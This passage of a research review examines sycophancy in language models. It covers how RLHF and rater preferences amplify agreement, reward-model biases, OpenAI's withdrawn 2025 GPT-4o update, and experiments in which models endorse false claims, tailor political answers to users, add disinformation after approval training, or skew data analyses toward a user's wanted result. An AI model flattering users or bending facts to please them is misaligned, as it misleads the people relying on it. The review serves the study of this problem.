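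where *p* is the base model's rate of agreement, *m*₁ is the average of exp(β*r*) among its agreeing answers and *m*₀ is the average among its corrections. In the example this is 0.21 × 4.67 / 4.12, or 24 percentage points.

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the base model gives the two answers equally often and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same one. Suppose the base model has learned the facts about muscle well and agrees with the user only 1 percent of the time. With the same scores and β, agreement rises only to about 2.7 percent. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conclude that confident knowledge effectively eliminates the amplification.

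This protection, however, depends on the pressure being moderate. Training multiplied the odds of agreement by 2.7 in both cases, and the confident model agreed less afterward only because it started from much lower odds. If β were 20 instead of 2, the model that began at 1 percent would agree more than 99 percent of the time after training.

When β is small, exp(β*r*) is close to 1 + β*r*, so the change in agreement is roughly β*p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between the mean score of agreeing answers and the mean score of corrections. In the first example, this approximation gives 21 points, compared with the exact 24. Under weak optimisation, therefore, agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections, which is the mean-gap condition.

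Under strong optimisation, mean reward can be a poor guide because a few exceptional answers can dominate. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while one correction in a hundred scores 10 and the rest score 0, so corrections average 0.1. At β = 0.1 agreement rises, as the gap in means predicts. At β = 1 it falls, because the rare excellent corrections are weighted by exp(10), about 22,000, and outweigh everything else. Conversely, a few high-scoring flattering answers could come to dominate a model's output even though the reward model scores corrections higher on average.

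### From raters' bias to the reward

A gap in scores between agreeing answers and corrections can come only from mixed pairs, in which raters compare one answer of each kind. Comparing two agreeing answers shows which one raters like better, but it can't raise agreeing answers as a group above corrections. For each mixed pair, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, log(*P* / (1 − *P*)), and then average across pairs. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, this average equals the mean gap in the learned reward. When raters favour agreement by this measure, the learned reward does too, and weakly optimising a model for that reward makes it agree more.

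Raters can choose agreement more often than not without the reward favouring it, because log-odds give extra weight to lopsided comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a typical correction 60 percent of the time, and the tenth, which is embarrassingly servile, beats it 1 percent of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54 percent of mixed comparisons, but the average log-odds for agreement are slightly negative, so the reward favours correction.

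Human choices never fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so the paper also gives a margin for this error. If all the probabilities lie between 10 and 90 percent, and the reward model is off by two percentage points on average, a positive reward gap is certain only when the average log-odds exceed 0.22. Raters who steadily preferred agreement in 55 or 56 percent of comparisons would roughly meet that threshold.

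This kind of bias doesn't favour either side of a debate, so a reward model trained on requests from both sides can learn to reward agreement itself. The argument that findings about human accountability apply to language models depends on this.

Raters might choose this way for at least two reasons. They may find an answer kinder or more supportive when it goes along with the user, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they may share the belief and favour the answer that matches their own opinion. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest where the same person writes the request and judges the answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia call this the author-coupling conjecture, but they did not test it.

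### Do raters prefer agreement?

Earlier work suggested that raters' preferences lead models to agree with users. In 2024 Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for its truthfulness and other qualities. This preference became the usual explanation of sycophancy.

The most detailed check so far gives it weaker support. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human comparisons. Chatbot Arena consists of votes by users of a public website. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries and is meant to capture diverse values. A language model graded how far each answer went along with the user's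 claim, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and judged whether the claim was valid. On a separate set of 299 examples, its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human labellers 92 percent of the time.

The table shows, in percentage points, the share of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer was preferred minus the share in which the less agreeable answer was preferred.

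| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual, valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters' overall preference for agreeable answers is small. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. When the two answers differed, the more agreeable one won 59 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 percent in Community Alignment. Much of the preference also comes from cases where agreeing is right, such as when a user makes a valid factual claim.

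Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters may have good reasons to prefer agreement, but a model trained on their choices may still learn a broad link between agreement and reward. They did not train models on the data to see whether this happens.

The Chatbot Arena figure, +23.4, looks most like flattery. These voters were judging answers to their own requests, and when they made an invalid moral claim they clearly preferred to have it endorsed, as the author-coupling conjecture predicts. But the HH-RLHF crowdworkers, who were playing the user, show only +3.4 on invalid claims and much more on valid ones. The datasets also differ in the requests, the models and the instructions to raters, so the comparison can't settle whether the conjecture is true. But it is evidence against a single human preference for agreement that every reward model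 will inherit.

### Do reward models favour agreement?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia looked for the bias in reward models themselves. They took questions from SycophancyEval, a test set by Sharma and colleagues, including 1,000 from the quiz collection TriviaQA and 817 from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure. In others, the user replied to the model's answer by saying it didn't seem right and asking whether the model was sure.

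For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 answers, 64 under an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. They scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons (DeBERTa-v3, OpenLLaMA-3B and Beaver-7B), which range from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

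The reward models ranked the correction first on most prompts. The estimate for the remaining prompts is also uncertain, because the two groups of answers came from different instructions and may differ in more than agreement. An answer written to support someone may sound warmer or more assured, and the researchers did not control for length or emotional intensity.

Their second experiment partly addresses this. They divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction had scored higher and used best-of-*N* selection, in which a model writes *N* answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The analysis has a matching theorem for this procedure, with *N* in place of β. This time the answers came from a different model, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on examples, which was not told to agree or correct. As *N* grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on prompts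 where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others.

The result is partly built into the design, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers. But the sorting also predicted what happened to ordinary answers, which it would not have done if the first experiment had picked up only the style of the special instructions. The same Llama model also agreed with users more often after full reinforcement learning than before. That comparison fits the theory but is a weak test of it, because it involves only one pair of models.

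The three reward models in these experiments are small and fairly old. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including several near the top of the current rankings. They kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no opinion, and then had the user suggest an answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models still favoured it at rates ranging from 24 percent of the time, for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, to 63 percent, for an older DeBERTa model.

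Some of this may be confusion rather than deference. When the user suggested the right answer, the DeBERTa model favoured it only 60 percent of the time, although it had ranked all of these answers correctly before the suggestion was added. Adding any suggestion seems to have disrupted its scoring. Confusion doesn't explain the result for a Llama-based reward model from the Allen Institute, which followed right suggestions 99.6 percent of the time and wrong ones 58 percent. That model had the relevant knowledge but gave the user's opinion more weight.

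Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by finding a direction in the reward model's internal activity that corresponds to agreement and deleting it. The method worked for simpler biases, such as a preference for longer answers, but failed for agreement. Whenever it reduced support for users who were wrong, it also reduced support for users who were right or did other damage. Agreement and quality overlap in these models, much as they do in the raters' choices.

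### Penalising agreement

If the reward for agreement is too high, developers could subtract something from it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive the smallest correction that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. Among all policies that agree with false claims no more often than the base model does, they look for the one closest to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. It turns out to be the policy one gets by training on the corrected reward *r* − λ*A*, where

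λ = max{0, (1/β) log(*m*₁ / *m*₀)}

In the worked example, λ is (1/2) log(7.39 / 2.72), or 0.5. The agreeing answers then score 0.5, the same as the corrections, and the model still agrees 30 percent of the time, so the penalty preserves the base model's sycophancy. The penalty also applies only where the user's view is false, so a developer needs to know which requests contain false views and needs a reliable way to detect agreement. A model under strong pressure may find answers that endorse the user's view in ways the detector misses.

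The researchers did not test this penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-*N* selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a related approach in which the reward is a weighted sum of explicit criteria. The reward was fitted to preferences from Gemma, an open Google model, which was guided by the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. This constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted reward still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Penalising sycophancy made models' evaluations of a text depend less on whether the user said they liked it, although some dependence remained even under strong penalties.

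The judge in that study was a language model, so replacing human raters with an AI and written principles may not remove the preference for agreement.

### Biases that raters share

A reward model averages over many raters, but averaging does not remove a bias that the raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that working conditions could produce such a bias. Companies often hire raters through a small number of contractors, and raters in the same workforce may share schedules, rules, pay and exposure to disturbing material. The authors suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

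Their arithmetic shows how a modest effect on raters could carry through to the model. Suppose 20 percent of judgments come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more validating answer. If raters would otherwise choose that answer 50 percent of the time, they now choose it 53 percent of the time across the whole dataset, however many judgments the developer collects. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this adds about 0.12 to the difference between the two answers' scores. With β at 2, as in the earlier example, two answers that would otherwise have been equally likely now have probabilities of about 56 percent for the more validating one and 44 percent for the other.

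Correlation between raters makes this average shift harder to measure but does not enlarge it. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within a group is 0.1, their judgments provide about as much statistical information as those of 48 independent raters. A developer who checks whether raters agree may be reassured by agreement that shared conditions caused.

All of these numbers are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from raters, and the evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see far more disturbing material than most people who compare chatbot answers. Their proposal is a hypothesis with a plan for auditing it. The tendency it describes also differs from agreement with a stated opinion, since a tired rater might reward a soothing answer to a user who has made no claim. If the hypothesis is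 right, users would receive answers suited to the raters' state.

### When developers trained on approval

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The company finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

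OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

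The update passed its checks for much the same reason that it went wrong. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead on the strength of the users' response. Like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the trial measured whether people liked the answers, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model had become sycophantic.

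The episode matches the theory well and comes close to the author-coupled case, since the people pressing the buttons were judging answers to their own requests. It is weaker as evidence of cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI published no experiment that isolated the new signal's effect.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a smaller controlled experiment with an AI judge in place of users. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on the judge's scores, which were based on written criteria for 20 attractive-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The researchers picked these values because they seemed likely to favour sycophantic answers. Another model wrote the criteria for social harmony without any mention of sycophancy, but they still rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user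 is factually wrong."

For each value, they trained one model on criteria that promoted it and another on criteria that promoted its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately on 39.9 percent of test prompts and the second on 36.9 percent. A model trained under a neutral judge did so on 37.9 percent. The difference between the two groups grew steadily, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250 and 1.7 after 500, as one would expect if further optimisation amplifies a fixed bias. The effect is small, and the researchers had chosen the values to produce it. When they chose values at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it.

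In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained models to win over an audience that had no particular reason to want agreement. Two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real products, candidates and news articles. GPT-4o mini played twenty people, each with a biography, who read two versions of a message and chose one. The researchers then trained the models on the versions the majority preferred.

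The models usually became more popular after training, at best winning 57.5 percent of contests against their untrained versions. Real people also preferred a trained Llama model's sales pitches to the untrained version's, choosing them in 520 of 925 pairs of pitches for the same product, or 56 percent. But in most comparisons the models also became less honest. The share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7 percent before training to 4.8 percent afterwards. One such post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

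Some of the other increases are less certain than they look. The 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing reported in the paper's abstract comes from one version of Llama, whose rate went from 2.3 to 2.6 percent, or from about 23 to about 27 misleading pitches out of 1,024. An AI grader checked the pitches three times. In two rounds it found 26 misleading pitches both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the other round.

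In one exception, disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell. Results also differed with a second simulated audience, which was described by age, income and other demographic facts instead of biographies. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims still rose on average, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. What a model learns when it is trained to win approval seems to depend a good deal on the audience.

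One of the two training methods is directly relevant to anticipation, because it taught models to predict how an audience would judge messages. The simulated readers also wrote down what they thought of the messages, and El and Zou trained some models to predict these thoughts as well as to imitate the winning messages. In direct contests, these models beat those trained only on winning messages, but on average they finished just 0.2 to 1.6 points above an even split, depending on the task. Most of the gain in popularity came without training in prediction. Even the models that received this training learned to comment on finished messages, which differs from anticipating a reaction while writing one.

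The models also wrote one message for a mixed group of readers without being told their views, so the experiment concerns the general pursuit of approval, not a shift toward a particular person's position. A later experiment by other researchers comes closer to studying such a shift by training a model on first-person reactions to its answers.

### The rater and the user

The formula for the trained model contains a request, an answer, a score and the pressure β. Like the simpler training rule in the case against transfer, it has no term for an expectation of being judged, and it doesn't settle whether a model forms one.

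Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove their theorem for any measurable property of an answer, so *A* in the formula could stand for one-sidedness or integrative complexity instead of agreement. Training would produce a model that writes more carefully for sceptical readers if raters happened to prefer more careful answers whenever a request mentioned such a reader, and not otherwise. The analysis is therefore compatible with all five predictions from the human experiments being correct, and also with the last four failing.

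RLHF also splits between the rater and the user two roles that a single discussion partner played in the 1989 experiment. The size of the gap between rater and user depends on the data. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers stood in for users, while the voters in Chatbot Arena and the people who rated ChatGPT's responses thumbs up or down were users themselves. Even so, their ratings could affect only a later version of the model, which would talk mostly to other people.

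During training, a model learns which kinds of answers raters score well for which requests, and this link carries over to its answers to users. In ordinary chat data, the person who states an opinion in the request is nearly always the person who will read the answer. A model that learned to agree with opinions in its prompt would earn the same scores on such data as one that learned to agree with its reader, so training would not favour either. The two models would behave differently only when the prompt contains one person's opinion and someone else will read the answer.

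## Experiments in which the model knows or infers the user's views

In language models, researchers have tested the first prediction, that a speaker shifts toward an audience's known opinion, far more often than the other four. The user's opinion can reach a model in at least three ways. The user may state a view or an affiliation, a stored profile or an earlier conversation may imply one, or the purpose of a request may reveal which result the user hopes for.

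### When the user states a view or an affiliation

In 2022, Perez and colleagues asked Anthropic's models multiple-choice questions from a political quiz and from surveys on philosophy and language technology. Before each question, the user described themselves in a way that revealed their views, and the models tended to pick the answer such a person would give. Larger models did this more. RLHF did not reduce the tendency and sometimes increased it.

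Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) repeated the tests on Google's PaLM models in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. Their results complicate the idea that raters cause the shift, because instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers without any comparisons by raters, raised the share of answers matching the user's view by 26 percentage points in the smallest model. Wei and colleagues suggest that the examples may never have taught the models to tell a user's opinion from an instruction. When nobody had expressed an opinion, all but the smallest of the tuned models almost always rejected sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, but the tuned models endorsed these sums when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with them.

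Recent commercial models show this behaviour, although the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Bard showed little of it in preliminary tests. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 500 questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans in a set of American opinion surveys. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", the figure fell to between 14 and 43 percent. The same opening from a progressive Democrat raised it to between 85 and 93 percent. An introduction from a university researcher moved it by no more than five points in any model, so the presence of an introduction does not by itself explain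 the larger shifts.

The partisan opening is ambiguous, because a model could read "as a conservative Republican" as a request to answer the way a conservative would. Törnberg and Schimmel offer two arguments against this reading. One is that they would expect ideologically committed models to resist such an instruction, but the models that leaned furthest left at the start moved furthest right for the conservative (a correlation of .80). However, each model's shift is measured from its starting point, so if an instruction brought all six models to roughly the same place, those that started furthest left would have to move furthest.

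Their other argument rests on a follow-up in which the models first guessed which answer the asker wanted to hear. When askers didn't introduce themselves, the models guessed the Democrats' preferred answer 75 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for a self-described progressive and 19 percent for a conservative. The models can evidently work out what a particular user would like. These guesses may not produce the models' own answers, however, since a left-leaning model might assume that the asker shares its view.

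The follow-up also shows a difference from the human experiments. Tetlock's unaccountable subjects were promised anonymity, so their ratings were a reasonable baseline. A model may still infer who is asking from a prompt with no introduction. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models who was likely to be asking, 94 percent of the replies named a researcher, a pollster or an academic. The models' apparent baseline may therefore already be partly an adjustment to the person they infer is asking.

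The models and the human subjects also differed in which audience they shifted more for. Tetlock's subjects leaned liberal and shifted more for a liberal partner than for a conservative one. He and his colleagues attributed this to the subjects' own leanings. The six models also leaned left, but they shifted much more for the conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel think this is because the models had little room to move further left.

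Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested newer models in a preregistered study. They combined five characteristics (political ideology, race, gender, age and education) into 2,700 short user biographies and followed each with questions from national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia. Eight models gave enough usable answers for this part of the study, and the answers of all eight moved toward the user's stated ideology. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberals and answers to conservatives was 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B, the largest of the eight. The other four characteristics made little difference.

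In the 1989 experiment, people's answers differed by 1.12 points on a seven-point scale between liberal and conservative audiences, or about 19 percent of the scale's range. The models' gaps run from 15 to 37 percent. The questions and procedures differ too much for a precise comparison, but the shift in current models is roughly as large as the one in people, or larger.

A conservative may favour a carbon tax, and a speaker who wants that person's approval should go by what they say about the tax, not by what conservatives usually think. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of political affiliation and stated opinion separately and together. They wrote 450 short news items, each containing evidence for both a left-wing and a right-wing position, and asked 13 models to comment. Some prompts described the user as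 a member of a political group, some included a first-person opinion with no clue to the writer's identity, and some included both. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 13, then scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

Every model shifted toward the views it associated with the user's group. Most also shifted toward a stated opinion, but the models that responded most to a group label tended to respond least to an opinion (a rank correlation of −.76). Llama 3.3 70B's comments were 10.3 points further right for a right-wing opinion than for a left-wing one, but only 4.6 points further right for right-wing groups than for left-wing ones. Kimi K2.5's comments differed by 15.8 points between groups but moved 5.2 points against stated opinions.

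Some models followed the user's political label even when the user's stated opinion contradicted it. When a user labeled a Committed Conservative expressed a left-wing opinion, the answers of Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved almost seven points to the right. The exact figures are uncertain because the scorers agreed less on prompts that combined a label with an opinion. The direction of the shift still fits poorly with accountability to a known audience, because both models moved away from the opinion the user had just expressed.

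The prompts may have encouraged this behaviour. Those with a group label presented the task as analysing the article for a user with this background, which comes close to asking for a tailored analysis. The opinion appeared beneath the article as more text to comment on, and a model might reasonably respond by supplying the other side. Fu and colleagues moved each signal to the other position for two of the models and still found both effects, but they did not run this check on Kimi.

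### When a profile or memory implies it

Most people who use a chatbot never state their politics, though their choice of words may reveal them. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked models the same policy questions in the vocabulary of opposing political sides, for instance about "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Changing the wording reversed the model's position in 16.9 percent of pairs for seven open-weight models and 4.2 percent for three closed ones. The wording also changes how the issue is described, so these results are weaker evidence that models respond to the user than the results with biographies.

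Assistants that remember their users have much more information about them. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for their ordinary queries over two weeks, averaging 90 each. The researchers then gave several models either a student's whole conversation history or a short memory profile distilled from it, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from Reddit posts in which the community judged that the poster had behaved badly. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

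A memory profile raised sycophantic replies by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The full history, which contained more information about the same student, raised them by only 12, 2 and 4 points. Only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, so that instruction may explain much of its larger effect. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable even after long conversations that had nothing to do with the student.

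A second task in the same study comes closer to Tetlock's question. The models explained possible government policies on ten political topics, with and without the student's history, and the students rated how well each explanation reflected their own views. On average the history made no significant difference, but when the model had inferred a student's views correctly, its explanations moved toward those views by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. People, too, shifted only when they knew what their audience thought. The evidence from models is correlational, because the researchers did not control which students revealed their politics, and they tested only two models.

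Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger and more tightly controlled test of profiles. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw unwarranted agreement from a model, each based on an invented person, and fourteen models answered every message under several conditions. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Using a profile of someone else instead made little difference to the models' rate of inappropriate agreement.

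That contrast rules out the mere presence of a profile as the cause, but it does not establish that the models tailored their answers to please the person described. The researchers had written each message to suit its supposed author, so a matching profile could also make the claim more credible than a mismatched one would, for instance by showing that the user has relevant experience.

Long conversations weakened the effect of the profile. Agreement was 2.4 points above the level without any context after about 32,000 tokens (word pieces) of unrelated questions on science and coding, and 3.5 points above it after an equally long conversation with the same person. Personal conversation without a profile added 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when it came from someone other than the supposed writer of the message. A model can't adopt this user's views from someone else's conversation, so some of the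 rise must come from the conversation's personal tone.

The models also agreed inappropriately with 34 percent of messages when the writer seemed closed to disagreement, and 14 percent when the writer seemed open to it. The models seem to have anticipated an unwelcome reaction, but the messages also differed in wording, and a message that discourages disagreement is in effect a request for agreement.

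### When the purpose of a request reveals the wanted result

A user may reveal what they hope to find without expressing an opinion. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, tested whether knowing the purpose of a task changes a model's judgment. (The "human accountability" in their subtitle means researchers' responsibility for how they use AI.) They gave GPT-4o-mini transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, and asked it to score the firm's business sentiment from −1 to 1. The firms were those in the S&P 500 from 2022 to 2024. In one version of the prompt, they added a sentence stating that the score would later help predict the firm's stock returns for a given month.

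To measure the sentence's effect, the researchers ranked the firms by score each month, simulated buying the top fifth and selling the bottom fifth, and compared the returns. The model's training data ended on 1 October 2023, so they analyzed the months before and after that date separately.

| Average monthly return, top fifth minus bottom fifth | Purpose not disclosed | Purpose disclosed |
|---|---|---|
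| Before the end of the training data | 1.069% | 1.552% |
| After the end of the training data | 2.239% | 2.269% |

Disclosing the purpose made the scores better at predicting returns, but only in months that the model's training data covered. This suggests that the model drew on memory, because the advantage should have continued after the training cutoff if disclosure had led the model to read the transcripts more carefully. A model trained on news about how a company fared in 2022 can let that knowledge influence its score, and a sentence about predicting returns makes the knowledge relevant. The statistical support is moderate, with a p-value of about .05 in a test of whether the advantage changed at the cutoff. A parallel experiment, in which the model scored competitive pressure and the researchers predicted earnings, gave similar results.

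Cao and colleagues compare the effect to sycophancy, since in both cases the model adjusts to cues about which answer is desirable. But the experiment is weak evidence about accountability, because the added sentence does not indicate whether anyone hopes for a high or low score, so there is no audience opinion to move toward. The sentence gives the model a more specific task, and using all the information it has would be sensible if the user really wanted a forecast. In a later version of the paper, Cao and colleagues add that further prompt instructions did not fully remove the bias and that unintended hints earlier in a conversation could also produce it.

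*Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) includes prompts in which the user wants a particular result. Allen and Peterson simulated the prices of medical procedures at 50 hospitals, some of which merged, so they knew the true effect of the mergers. The mergers eventually raised prices by 7 to 10 percent in three departments and not at all in three others, for an average of about 4 percent. They asked 14 models to analyse the data with statistical software. The neutral prompt asked whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. Another began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices post merger", and a third said the user wanted to show that they did not. There were 2,160 runs, including those on a second dataset that relabelled the hospitals as shops.

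Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were among the most accurate models under the neutral prompt, but they also reduced their estimates sharply when the user wanted to show that prices had not risen. Allen and Peterson suggest that accuracy and this shift may be linked, because an analyst who can see several defensible ways to analyse the data has more chances to choose one that gives the desired answer, and may also be better at recognising what the user wants. The evidence for this pattern across models is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. It comes from only 14 models, and the measure divides each change by the model's neutral estimate, which makes it unstable when that estimate is close to zero.

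The paper anticipates the objection that language models naturally respond to their prompts. It argues that a calculator that returned 5 for 2 + 2 because its user needed a 5 would be broken, and that the data and the question were the same in every condition. This is a good reason to distrust the models as analysts, but it doesn't separate deference to the user from obedience to an instruction, because each directional prompt also told the model to use the data to show the desired effect. A research assistant might follow that instruction to win approval, or might think the job was to build the best case for one side.

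### Whether thinking first makes models agree more

In the 1989 experiment, people shifted toward their audience's views only if they wrote down their thoughts first. If models behaved the same way, they would agree with the user more after reasoning and hardly at all when answering immediately.

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with six older models. Each model first answered a question with no opinion in the prompt. The user then suggested a different, wrong answer, and the model either replied immediately or reasoned step by step first. The table shows how often the models adopted the suggestion on factual and mathematical questions they had answered correctly.

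| Model | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% |

Reasoning reduced agreement in five of the six models, the opposite of the human pattern. The comparison is less informative for o3-mini, which reasons internally even when the prompt asks only for an answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a real exception, since reasoning doubled its agreement here and nearly doubled it on questions it had originally got wrong.

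Models also agree less with other agents when they reason before answering. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), twelve models went along with a unanimous majority 13.3 percent of the time when they answered directly and 6.7 percent when they reasoned first. The length of the reasoning seems to matter less. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, reports only a weak and inconsistent relation between length and sycophantic answers.

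Feng and colleagues also used about 3,000 items without a correct answer, including everyday moral dilemmas and questions about social attitudes. These are a closer comparison with Tetlock's policies than facts and sums are, because no calculation settles whether capital punishment is justified, whereas working through a sum can reveal that the user is wrong. The models adopted the user's suggestion more often on these items than on factual questions, but reasoning still reduced agreement in most cases.

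One exception is Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, in which the two models that reason before they answer, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, moved furthest toward the conservative user. They ended closer to Democrats on only 14 or 15 percent of the questions. But they differ from the other four models in many ways besides reasoning, and nobody tested them with the reasoning turned off. On present evidence, the order effect in people does not carry over to models in general. People and models differ more in their immediate answers. People who rated the policies first gave almost identical ratings whether their audience was liberal or conservative, while most models that answer at once still shift toward the user's views, often more than when they reason.

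When models do give way, their reasoning looks more like that of people. On the items without a correct answer, Feng and colleagues found that the reasoning typically listed the advantages of the user's option and ignored its drawbacks. Tetlock's subjects likewise listed more thoughts on their partner's side and fewer on the other. On factual questions, the models' reasoning more often supported one answer and then switched abruptly to the user's. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examines the sentences at which a small reasoning model committed to a user's wrong suggestion, and classes 41 percent of them as plausible-sounding but false arguments for it.

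Feng and colleagues also tracked which answer three of the models favoured internally as the reasoning went on. In some cases a model favoured its original answer at first and the user's by the end. In those cases at least, the reasoning did more than justify a choice the model had already made. Tetlock and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about their subjects.

### A known view without a demand for justification

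All of these experiments vary what the model knows about the user, but the model is never told that it will have to explain or defend its answers. In the 1989 experiment, by contrast, everyone who learned their partner's views also expected to defend their own.

Models shift toward the user's views even when the prompt doesn't announce that they will be held accountable. But in nearly all of these prompts, the person with the opinion will also read the reply, so the shift is consistent with both a model that responds only to the text and one that has learned to treat every user as a judge.

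## Experiments that change who will see the answer

The second prediction is that a speaker shifts further when it must answer to the person whose opinion it knows. In an ordinary chat, the user both holds the opinion and reads the reply, so testing this prediction on models requires separating the two roles. Researchers have tried this in two ways, neither of which the 1989 experiment used. Some attribute the opinion to someone other than the user. Others attribute it to the user but tell the model that the user will never see the answer.

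The two most detailed studies seem to disagree, though they cover different subjects. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad studied factual claims and found that models adopt a user's false claim about equally often whether or not the user will see the answer. Li and colleagues studied responses to the user's own conduct and opinions and found that models often withhold a criticism from the person it concerns. Each study also has a design weakness that matters a good deal for the question of accountability.

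### One false claim from several sources

Shapira and colleagues started from multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and added one sentence endorsing a wrong option. In one version, the sentence gave the user's own view ("I believe the answer is B"). In others, the user attributed that option to a friend, a professor of the subject, a standard textbook, or two experts who agreed independently. In another version, the model called a lookup tool, which returned the wrong option. The model had to reply with only a letter.

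Models differed greatly in how often they deferred to the user. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's wrong answer on 21 percent of questions, and Claude Sonnet 5, from the same company, on 78 percent. Credible outside sources influenced the models more than the user did, which is the main evidence that the models treat the user's view as one claim among others.

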